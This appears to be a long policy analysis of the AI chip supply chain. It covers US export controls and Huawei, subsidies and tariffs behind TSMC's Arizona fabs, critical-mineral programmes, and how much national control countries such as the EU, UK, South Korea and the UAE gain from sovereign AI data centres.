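Supporters of the controls can point out that Huawei adds much less computing power than Nvidia, despite government support and unmet demand. Chinese developers' apparent use of banned Blackwells also suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate substitute. But it also shows that the controls leaked, so China's real disadvantage has been smaller than Huawei's output implies. The November rule will test how much smaller that disadvantage has been.

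Critics argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, said that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country". The Trump administration made a related argument when it allowed H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them over.

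*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are gaining market share as Nvidia retreats. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to take nearly all of the Chinese market. Because chips are scarce there, even a 90% share may provide very little computing power. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, though exports would leave fewer accelerators for its customers in China.

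The H200 episode is some evidence that American controls were not the main reason for China's policy of self-reliance, because China blocked most deliveries of the chips when Washington offered them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. China had also set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad controls. The controls probably sped up an existing policy, mainly by forcing companies such as Tencent to buy chips they would otherwise have avoided. Lifting the controls now would not necessarily reverse that policy.

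The two readings also apply to different controls. Banning sales of finished chips creates customers for Huawei, while banning sales of EUV machines and HBM makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. A government could therefore relax the first ban and keep the second without contradiction, as the United States did in January. The risk is that Chinese companies would use the imported chips to build better AI while domestic suppliers caught up in memory and lithography.

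Controls on machines and memory also risk retaliation, such as China's ban on gallium and germanium exports after the December 2024 rule. China has more leverage over yttrium, so the next round of controls could harm the United States more than the last one did. The benefit of the controls will also shrink if Chinese HBM production grows as Epoch AI expects. The controls therefore limit China's computing power most between now and about 2030, so they are most valuable to the United States if AI progress in those years matters more than who leads the chip industry afterwards.

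## Programmes to move chip and mineral production

Governments have tried to reduce their dependence on concentrated supplies by paying companies to build fabs, packaging plants and refineries in safer places. The largest programme is American. Its main result so far for AI accelerators is one working TSMC fab in Arizona, which still sends its chips to Taiwan for packaging.

### Grants, tax credits and a stake in Intel

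The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories. It also created a tax credit for 25% of what a company spends on a factory and its machines. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35% for equipment that enters service from 2026. TSMC's grant was $6.6 billion, for three factories that it then expected to cost $65 billion. A 25% credit on that spending would be worth up to $16 billion and a 35% credit up to $23 billion, much more than the grant.

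The 2022 act limits the credit to projects whose construction starts by the end of 2026, and Congress kept that deadline when it raised the rate. That gives companies a reason to break ground early, even on plants they will finish slowly. TSMC held the groundbreaking ceremony for its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December.

Most of the grant money went to companies that make wafers. SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana and Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona most directly address what the United States lacks for AI, but together they were awarded less than $0.9 billion. SK Hynix held its groundbreaking in Indiana on 27 August 2026, and the Korean news site iNews24 reports a planned investment of over $4 billion.

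In August 2025, the Trump administration converted grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid into a 9.9% stake in the company, at $20.47 a share. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in CHIPS funds and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat, but it received warrants for another 5%. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the business.

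The deal gives taxpayers a share of any recovery at Intel, but it gave the company little money that Washington had not already promised. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the government owns a tenth of Intel and sets the tariffs that Intel's rivals pay. Intel started mass production on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona in October 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. It lacks large outside customers. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in July that government money was "nice to have", but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust decide who wins orders.

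### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

In January 2026, the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The same duty applies to H200s on their way to China. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so $143.2 billion of computer processing units could enter the country largely untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). At the full rate, the tariff on them would have been about $36 billion. American factories couldn't have replaced those imports, so the tariff would mainly have made AI data centres more expensive.

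The exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that the government had not published a review that was due on 1 July and could remove the exemption. In September, commerce secretary Lutnick promised a "targeted" tariff that would spare companies producing in the United States, but gave no rate or date, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). The threat of a tariff can attract investment without raising any revenue, but a fab runs for decades and the next president could drop the tariff.

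Under the trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced in January, a Taiwanese company building an American fab may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once it opens. If the fab is planned to make 100,000 wafers a year, the company can import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free during construction. After the fab opens, the company can import 150,000 and make 100,000 locally. The tariff-free total stays the same, but 40% of it is now made in the United States, which matches the administration's target for domestic production of advanced chips.

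The agreement also includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and a second sum of $250 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes the second sum as "additional Taiwan investment", but in January the two sides called it credit guarantees, which cost Taiwan money only if borrowers default. The same release attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion pledge to the deal, while Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. Both probably played a part, since TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan, where American tariffs give it no incentive to build.

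### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. At the December groundbreaking, Trump put the total at $365 billion after Wei mentioned an additional $100 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that this was its July pledge and the total was unchanged (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026)). The planned $265 billion is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026, and Wei told analysts in July that he had no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion.

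The money would pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants. TSMC's current plans include six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and the company intends to add several more plants. The table shows the plants it has started.

| Plant | Process | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
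| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction, with production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early construction |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December, no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction, with opening expected by 2029 |

The date for the second fab comes from Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. It is slightly earlier than the company's previous target, but in December 2022 TSMC expected N3 production to begin there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The third fab should start receiving machines in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If it then takes as long as the second fab to begin production, it could be producing in 2028.

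TSMC may also build elsewhere in the United States. In October, Wei said that a team was assessing sites in Texas and that the company was discussing Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is planning. He said TSMC would share a factory only if TSMC operated it.

Much of what TSMC's Arizona site makes today isn't for AI. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the site is producing over 100 million chips for Apple this year. If these chips average one square centimetre, a wafer yields about 575 good ones, and Apple's order takes about 14,500 wafers a month. Many of Apple's chips are smaller, so the true number of wafers may be lower. TSMC originally planned the first fab for 20,000 wafers a month, and industry estimates of its capacity now go up to 30,000. Apple could be using about half of the output, with Nvidia, AMD and others sharing the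 rest.

### How much of its own AI demand could the United States meet?

No official count answers this, but a rough calculation is possible. It measures everything in wafers of accelerator logic dies a month:

domestic share = wafers that American plants can process for AI ÷ wafers that American demand requires

**Demand in 2026.** On Epoch AI's trend, the world will add about 30 million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026. If 70% of that goes to the United States, and one wafer yields 25 Blackwell-class accelerators worth 2.5 H100-equivalents each, American demand is 28,000 wafers a month (21 million ÷ 62.5 ÷ 12). This counts only what suppliers can deliver, which is less than buyers want.

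If demand for wafers grows by 40% a year, a little slower than TSMC's expected revenue growth of 44% in 2026, it will reach 28,000 × 1.4⁴, or about 108,000 wafers a month, in 2030.

**Supply.** We assume that in 2026 accelerators get 5,000 Arizona wafers a month, of which American plants could package 500. For 2030, we assume that TSMC's first three fabs make 60,000 wafers a month, half of them for AI, and that Intel's and Samsung's American plants add 5,000. We also assume that the new packaging plants can handle 20,000 wafers a month and that Micron makes enough HBM in the United States for 7,500.

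| Share of American demand | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies made in the United States | 18% | 32% |
| Dies made and packaged there | 2% | 19% |
| Dies made and packaged there with American-made HBM | 0% | 7% |

The 2030 results depend heavily on demand. If demand grew by 25% a year, American plants could make 51% of the dies and package 29%. At 60% growth, the shares would be 19% and 11%. A year's delay to TSMC's packaging plant would also make the 2030 results much worse, because the plant would have only just opened.

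The 2030 figure for logic chips is plausible compared with TSMC's long-term plan. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond once the company has completed all the fabs it has announced. If all TSMC's plants devoted the same share of their output to AI, and the United States took 70% of the accelerators, Arizona would cover 43% of American demand, but some time after 2030.

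In an emergency, the government could order the Arizona fabs to prioritise AI chips. Using all 60,000 TSMC wafers for AI would raise the logic share for 2030 to about 60%, but leave fewer chips for phones and ordinary servers. It would add no finished accelerators without matching packaging and memory. By these estimates, the administration's 40% target is achievable for logic dies in the early 2030s but unrealistic for finished accelerators by January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

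### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan promised TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for two fabs in Kumamoto, in the south of the country. The first has made older types of chip since late 2024. TSMC has since changed its plan for the second to N3, with volume production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). That would give accelerator designers an N3 source outside Taiwan and the United States, though Kumamoto has serious earthquakes too.

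The second project is a bet on a new company, Rapidus. The Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it by 2025 and planned to raise the total to ¥2.9 trillion. Rapidus produced its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, using technology from IBM, and aims for mass production in 2027. Achieving a good yield on large dies is much harder than making a working transistor. Emiko Higashi, who advises Japan's industry ministry, said at a Taipei forum that Rapidus "ultimately has to succeed on its own" (Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026)).

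South Korea mainly subsidises expansion at home. It raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investments to 20% in 2025 and offered a support package of ₩33 trillion ($23 billion), much of it in loans. Samsung and SK Hynix are building a large cluster of fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul. Building there should relieve the memory shortage sooner than building abroad would, but it puts even more of the world's HBM production within range of North Korean missiles.

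The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to raise the European Union's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but in 2025 the EU's auditors cited a forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled the largest project, a €30 billion site at Magdeburg in Germany, in July 2025, although the German government had offered about €10 billion in aid. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is going ahead, but TSMC says the venture will make chips for cars and industry.

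All 27 member states called for a successor to the act in September 2025, with faster approval of aid and more money for skills, and the European Commission has been preparing one. A new law can speed up subsidies, but it can't easily create customers for a leading-edge fab. Europe has few large designers of AI chips, so such a fab would have to compete with fabs in Arizona for American orders.

### Making a refinery worth building

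Minerals need a different kind of help. A refinery costs much less than a fab, but China can lower prices just as it opens. Governments have used four main tools:

- **A price floor** guarantees the producer a minimum price, and the government pays the difference when the market is lower.
- **A purchase guarantee** promises that someone will buy the output.
- **An equity stake** gives the company capital that it doesn't have to repay.
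- **A stockpile** buys material in normal times for use during a cut.

In July 2025 the Pentagon combined an investment, a loan and a purchase guarantee in an agreement with MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California. The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred shares, which together with warrants could give it about 15% of the company. It also lent $150 million for separating heavy rare earths, and guaranteed that everything made at a new magnet factory would have buyers for ten years. The factory should start up in 2028 and bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, a few per cent of China's output.

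The price floor is $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main magnet material, also for ten years. When the market price P is lower, the government pays

payment = (110 − P) × quantity in kilograms

MP Materials made about 2,600 tonnes of the oxide in 2025. At $60 a kilogram, close to the market price when the two sides signed, the Pentagon would pay the company $130 million a year on that output. If the price rose to $150 after the new factory opened, the Pentagon would instead receive 30% of the amount above the guaranteed price, or about $31 million. China can no longer bankrupt the company by cutting prices, but price cuts would increase what American taxpayers owe under the agreement.

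A price floor is better than a tariff for magnet buyers because they still pay the market price. But the government has given the floor to only one company, and a more efficient rival without one may struggle to find investors. The deal also does little to increase the supply of yttrium, AI's most exposed mineral, because Mountain Pass contains hardly any.

Gallium is a better target for these programmes because its market is small. In October 2025, the United States and Australia agreed to support a plant at an alumina refinery in Western Australia that would recover 100 tonnes of gallium a year, about five times American consumption. Korea Zinc, a South Korean refiner, plans a smelter in Tennessee, backed by the American government, that would produce gallium and germanium from around 2029. If both projects work, a Chinese ban on either metal would be much less dangerous.

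Stockpiles cost least when they are bought before a shortage. The United States imported 470 tons of yttrium oxide in 2024. A year's supply would have cost under $3 million at the European price of January 2025, $6 a kilogram. At the North American price of November 2026, it would cost about $775 million, if that much were available. In February 2026, the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a reserve of minerals for civilian industry with about $12 billion in loans and private capital. The reserve is large enough to hold years of supply of the minor metals, but buying yttrium quickly in such a small market would raise prices for the coating firms it is meant to protect.

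### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that covers the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Taiwan, which has the most important foundry, and the Netherlands, which has the only maker of EUV machines, took part in the first summit but did not sign the declaration there.

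The members say they will reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, protect sensitive technology, respond to dumping and look for joint projects. The declaration is not binding, sets no budget or production target, and does not require members to share their chips or minerals in a crisis.

In its first months, Pax Silica produced signatures and announcements, while the money for new plants came from national programmes and bilateral deals, such as the one for the Australian gallium plant. A lack of output after one year proves little, because a new refinery takes longer to build. The more serious weakness is that members haven't promised to share supplies. During the Hormuz closure, Japan and South Korea apparently let LNG cargoes go to Taiwan partly because they needed its chips, but Pax Silica doesn't oblige them to do so again.

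### Is the insurance worth its price?

Glenn Tiffert of Stanford University's Hoover Institution argued at the Taipei forum that companies buy less protection against supply disruptions than would be good for the economy as a whole. A company that buys from the cheapest fab beats a more cautious rival in every normal year. In a crisis it loses its own sales, but it doesn't pay for the losses of carmakers, their workers and everyone else. Tiffert wants allies to keep enough spare capacity to withstand a disruption, without copying whole supply chains, and to treat the higher price of chips as an insurance premium.

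The value of such insurance is roughly

value per year = chance of a crisis × loss × share of the loss avoided

Bloomberg's estimate of a 3.2% loss from a blockade is equivalent to about $1 trillion for the United States. If the chance of a blockade is 2% a year and the new plants would avoid a tenth of the loss, they are worth $2 billion a year as insurance. TSMC expects foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, or $5 billion to $7 billion a year on its 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. At the same 2% chance, the plants would have to avoid about 30% of the loss from a blockade, or about 15% of the loss from a war, to justify that cost.

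This comparison is inexact because the cost includes fabs in Japan and Germany, while the benefit covers only the United States. But it shows that the case for subsidy is weakest today as protection for AI. As long as Arizona's accelerator dies have to go to Taiwan for packaging, they would prevent almost none of AI's loss. Phone chips need simpler packaging, which companies can do in many countries, so the existing fab protects Apple more than it protects Nvidia. Spending on packaging and HBM would protect AI more than spending on another fab.

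Critics also worry about duplicated capacity. The new fabs are needed at present because TSMC can't meet demand, and Wei expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030. But if AI spending fell sharply, the most expensive plants would be the first to lose money, and the governments that had paid for them would come under pressure to pay again. The United States, Japan and Germany have all paid TSMC to build on their territory, and these competing subsidies make the problem worse because TSMC can use one government's offer to bargain for more from another.

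American fabs also rely on people and materials from Asia. TSMC sent hundreds of engineers from Taiwan to get the first Arizona fab running, and its research remains in Taiwan. David Feith, a former White House official, says factory permits and labour restrictions could still hold back Taiwanese companies in the United States, and the country will depend on Taiwan's hardware industry for many years (Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He wants suppliers of circuit boards and older chips to move as well. Some suppliers have started to, such as Taiwan's GlobalWafers, which opened a silicon-wafer plant in Texas in 2025. Photoresist still comes mostly from Japan, which is a more secure source than Taiwan, but a war in the region could also disrupt that supply.

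### What Taiwan wants to keep

Taiwan has reasons to limit how much chip production moves abroad, including the belief that its chips help protect it. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described a rule that would limit TSMC's overseas plants to processes two generations behind its newest. TSMC's plans already leave a long gap between production in Taiwan and in Arizona. Its N3 process entered volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and should reach Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. The gap for N2 could be about four years.

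Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, rejects the fear of some in Taiwan that Washington is hollowing out the island's chip industry. TSMC's building plans support his view. In October, the company added another N3 fab to them, in the southern city of Tainan, with production due to start in the first half of 2028. Taiwan may also benefit from some of the shift abroad. Tiffert points out that the chip industry is growing faster than the island's supply of engineers, and warns Taiwan against depending on chips as Detroit depended on cars.

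The delay also affects AI companies less than it seems to, because phone makers usually adopt a new process first and the main accelerators moved to N3 only in 2026. If the second Arizona fab opens on time, it will be about a year behind Taiwan in making N3 accelerator dies. Taiwan could therefore keep its newest process in Taiwan for several years and still let Arizona make the dies that AI companies need most. American control over a complete accelerator would then depend on packaging and memory, which Taiwan's rule on new processes does little to restrict.

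## National computing capacity and what sovereignty it gives

Most countries can't make leading AI chips, even with large subsidies, so they build or host AI data centres. Governments often call this "sovereign AI", a policy of keeping computing capacity, data or models under national control. The accelerators in these data centres nearly always come from American companies, so the data centres give a country only some kinds of control.

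### Why build data centres for another country's chips?

The most practical reason for a government to own computing capacity is access during a shortage, when rental prices rise and a university can't outbid OpenAI. A government that owns machines can let a university or a hospital use them first.

Governments also want health and military records to stay under their own law, and they worry about losing services they rent. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) warns that unilateral decisions abroad could interrupt European cloud services. Gulf states, which have cheap energy and plenty of capital, also want an industry that will outlast oil.

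Adopting AI quickly can conflict with controlling it, because the quickest way to adopt it is usually through an American cloud service. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that for countries behind the frontier, quick adoption can matter more than control.

### Four kinds of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines where AI data centres are, which countries' companies own them, and which countries' companies supply their accelerators. Legal jurisdiction is worth adding as a separate kind of control, because foreign law can apply to a data centre through its operator or its software. The analysis of suppliers should also cover power equipment.

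| Control over | What it lets a government do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inspect, tax, seize or switch off the machines | A foreign owner withdraws its staff or software |
| Ownership | Decide who uses the machines and at what price | A foreign government gives orders to the software supplier |
| Legal jurisdiction | Keep foreign officials from demanding data or stopping the service | A seller refuses to deliver more chips |
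| Supply of parts | Repair and expand without foreign permission | Accidents and attacks at home |

Many countries lack even the first kind. Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine leading cloud companies with about 70% of the world market and found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres), 132 of which had AI accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had machines for training models. The survey leaves out government supercomputers and smaller companies, so a few more countries have some capacity.

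Storing data within a country's borders isn't enough to give that country full control over them. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the data are stored. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

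Cloud companies now sell products meant to give countries more control over their computing. In France, for example, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in French data centres but needs Google's updates to keep the service current. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI increase domestic control but often shift dependence rather than remove it.

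Owning accelerators protects a country's existing services from a sudden cutoff but does little to protect its ability to compete in AI. A foreign company can switch off a rented service in a day, while accelerators in a national data centre keep running after deliveries end. At the failure and growth rates used for the Taiwan scenario, 90% of them still work after two years, but the world's computing power grows 6.35-fold, so the country's share of it falls by 86% (1 − 0.90 ÷ 6.35).

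### What four governments are getting for their money

The British and South Korean figures come from government and company announcements in 2025.

| | Built or bought | Planned | Money | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | JUPITER, with about 24,000 accelerators, and smaller supercomputers | Up to seven "gigafactories" of about 100,000 accelerators each | €30 billion, a third of it public | Nvidia and AMD |
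| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 accelerators, and smaller machines | 20 times as much public AI capacity by 2030 | Up to £2 billion of public money | Mostly Nvidia |
| South Korea | About 13,000 accelerators bought by the state | Over 260,000 for the state and four companies | ₩1.46 trillion ($1 billion) for the first 13,000 | Nvidia |
| United Arab Emirates | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, not yet in service | 5 gigawatts | $30 billion for the first gigawatt | Nvidia |

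**The European Union** has had the most success with scientific computing. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists JUPITER, in Germany, among the world's ten most powerful systems and gives 2027 as the expected date for a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France. The ranking overstates Europe's position because AI companies rarely enter their own clusters. JUPITER's accelerators equal roughly 24,000 H100s, or about 0.05% of the 50 million H100-equivalents the world should have at the end of 2026 if Epoch AI's trend continues.

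The gigafactories would be much larger, but none exists yet. The EU opened bidding for them on 30 July 2026. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* says the EU hopes to raise over €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this is committed.

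Seven sites with 100,000 Blackwell-class accelerators each would draw about 1.4 gigawatts. At the UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $42 billion, which is more than the EU hopes to raise. They would provide about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the world total at the end of 2026. If they took two years to open and the world total kept growing at the same rate, their share would be about 0.6%. Newer chips might raise it to 2%. The sites would also need grid connections, which are slow to get in much of Europe.

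**Europe's cloud law** deals with ownership and jurisdiction. The Commission calculates that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70%. If those three split 70% equally, they would add about 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration when it is calculated by company (3 × 23.3²), but 4,900 when it is calculated by country (70²), because all three are American. A European ministry that spreads its work across all three protects itself against one company's failure but not against an order from the US government.

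The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four assurance levels for cloud services and require member states to decide which public services need which level. It also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026) describes one means of doing this, acceleration zones with enough power set aside. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in November members of the European Parliament backed the goal of greater control over essential technologies. The act was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reviewed it later that month, so it has not yet changed purchasing.

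Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American cloud companies, argues that it discriminates against foreign providers (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026). Open Future expects it to preserve the status quo, because about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level and the second level would still allow arrangements with the large American companies (*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, 2026). Only the third level generally excludes foreign control, and the Commission could make exceptions for chosen countries.

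Open Future also objects that the assessment covers software but explicitly excludes hardware. The exclusion is convenient because no provider in Europe could pass a strict test of where its accelerators come from. But it means a European cloud company could earn a high sovereignty rating and still be unable to add any accelerators if the United States changed its export rules.

**The United Kingdom** has a public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The government plans to raise public AI capacity to about 109,000 H100-equivalents by 2030, which would take about 90 megawatts with Blackwell-class chips. It also forecast that Britain would need at least six gigawatts of AI data centres by then, so the public programme would provide about 1.5% of that. This may be enough for researchers, but British businesses will depend on private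 sites.

Many of those sites will serve American companies. In September 2025, Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a supercomputer in Loughton, near London, with more than 23,000 Nvidia accelerators. Nscale would provide and operate the data centre, and Microsoft would use it to sell cloud services. Microsoft would therefore decide who uses the machines, even though they are in Britain.

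**South Korea** is in a stronger position than the other three. The state bought its first 13,000 accelerators through the domestic cloud companies Naver, Kakao and NHN, so both the owners and the operators are Korean. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 Blackwell-class accelerators to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. These would equal about 650,000 H100s in computing capacity, six times the British public target.

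South Korea also makes many of the parts, including HBM, power transformers and large gas turbines. Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design accelerators, though in small numbers. But the country depends on Nvidia's Taiwanese-made logic chips, so a war over Taiwan would stop its AI expansion, even though accelerator makers around the world rely on Korean memory.

### The Emirates and the conditions on American chips

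The UAE's project is the largest of the four. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes the original plan, a 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi under G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners. In December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were finished and site testing was beginning. Since Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres, officials expect to spread the remaining gigawatts across the country and are considering putting some underground. G42 says work is going as planned.

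According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full size could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. Running at five gigawatts all year, it would use 44 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the four South Korean-built reactors at Barakah generate. To add power, the UAE is building a large solar plant with Chinese panels and batteries. The country has its own fuel and sunshine but imports nearly all the equipment that turns them into electricity.

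American control over the chips has shaped the project from the start. In late 2023, the United States in effect barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both had close ties to Chinese technology companies. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* recounts that flagship projects stopped or fell behind. Trump reversed the policy in May 2025. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal allowed 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building in the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that even a fifth was far more than the previous administration's rules would have allowed.

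In November 2025, the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough to fill about a third of the first 200 megawatts. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), promised exports stalled inside the administration until a new rule took effect on 10 July 2026.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

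- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Listed American companies and their subsidiaries, which include Amazon, Apple and xAI according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. Approved companies must also obey separate American rules on forbidden users and uses, so G42 can't simply rent its machines to a Chinese military supplier.

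G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their approval unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* interprets the rule as ending their approval automatically on that date if the Commerce Department does nothing. If they did become American companies, the US government would have direct legal authority over them, not just over the chips they buy. The UAE would still host its largest AI project and might still own it, but would give up much of its jurisdiction over the project.

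This arrangement gives Washington several ways to apply pressure short of a ban. It can let the deadline pass, remove one company from the list while leaving its rivals on it, or delay approval of the next chip. The pressure grows as the chips already delivered fall behind newer ones.

Washington's leverage over the Gulf has limits. ECFR reports that when Washington refused to supply chips in 2023, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few restrictions. China has few accelerators to spare now, but that could change by 2030. American companies would also have expensive machines in the UAE, where the government controls the electricity and access to the sites. Leber and colleagues argue that it's unclear what the United States received for the July concessions. A country can normally get the most in return for approving chip exports before the chips arrive, so Washington may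 have given up some of its bargaining power early.

### What can a smaller power do?

A complete national supply chain would prevent foreign governments from cutting off a country's access to chips. A state that expects a long conflict with the United States may value that security more than faster chips. China has come closest to building such a chain, but Huawei's accelerators are still years behind Nvidia's. Almost no other country could afford to build one. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone is about 25 times what Britain plans to spend on public computing by 2030, and TSMC still needs Dutch machines and Korean memory. Even the United States would make only about 7% of its accelerators entirely at home in 2030, according to the estimates for American production above.

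Allies could share capacity instead. Suppose five countries each want 20,000 accelerators in reserve, but only two are likely to need them at once. Together they could manage with 40,000 instead of 100,000. European scientists already share supercomputers in this way. But a war over Taiwan would leave all five short at the same time, and the country hosting the machines might then serve itself first, as Germany did when it banned exports of medical masks in March 2020 while its EU partners were also desperate for them. ECFR wants Europe and the Gulf to band together against American and Chinese pressure. That could improve their terms as customers, but neither makes leading accelerators, so it wouldn't give them another supplier.

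The Netherlands relies on other countries' need for ASML's EUV lithography machines. Every leading-edge foundry depends on them, so it would be risky for any government to cut the Dutch off from chips. A small country could never have afforded the whole supply chain, but it can protect one stage and use it to bargain. South Korea has a similar asset in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A government can't easily use an indispensable company as leverage, though. If the Dutch government stopped exports of EUV machines, existing fabs would keep running for a time, and the later chip shortage would hurt Dutch buyers too. ASML also makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, which gives the US government leverage over the company. And the Netherlands has never allowed exports of EUV machines to China, so it can't threaten to cut them off. ASML's monopoly did not stop China from blocking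 exports of finished chips from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its control order in November.

A country can't easily create such a company on purpose, and it can lose one to a foreign buyer. Britain's Arm designed the architecture of the processors that Nvidia pairs with many of its accelerators, but the Japanese investor SoftBank bought Arm in 2016.

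Renting from several suppliers is the cheapest policy, and it keeps a country from being stuck with old accelerators, which age quickly. Brookings (2026) argues for "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependencies, diversify suppliers and require technical standards that make switching easy. India has taken a middle course by subsidising private data centre companies to rent out accelerators for about ₹65 ($0.75) an hour. The government said in late 2025 that 38,000 were available this way. The objection to renting is that most suppliers are American or use American chips, and a renter has no claim on the machines when they become scarce.

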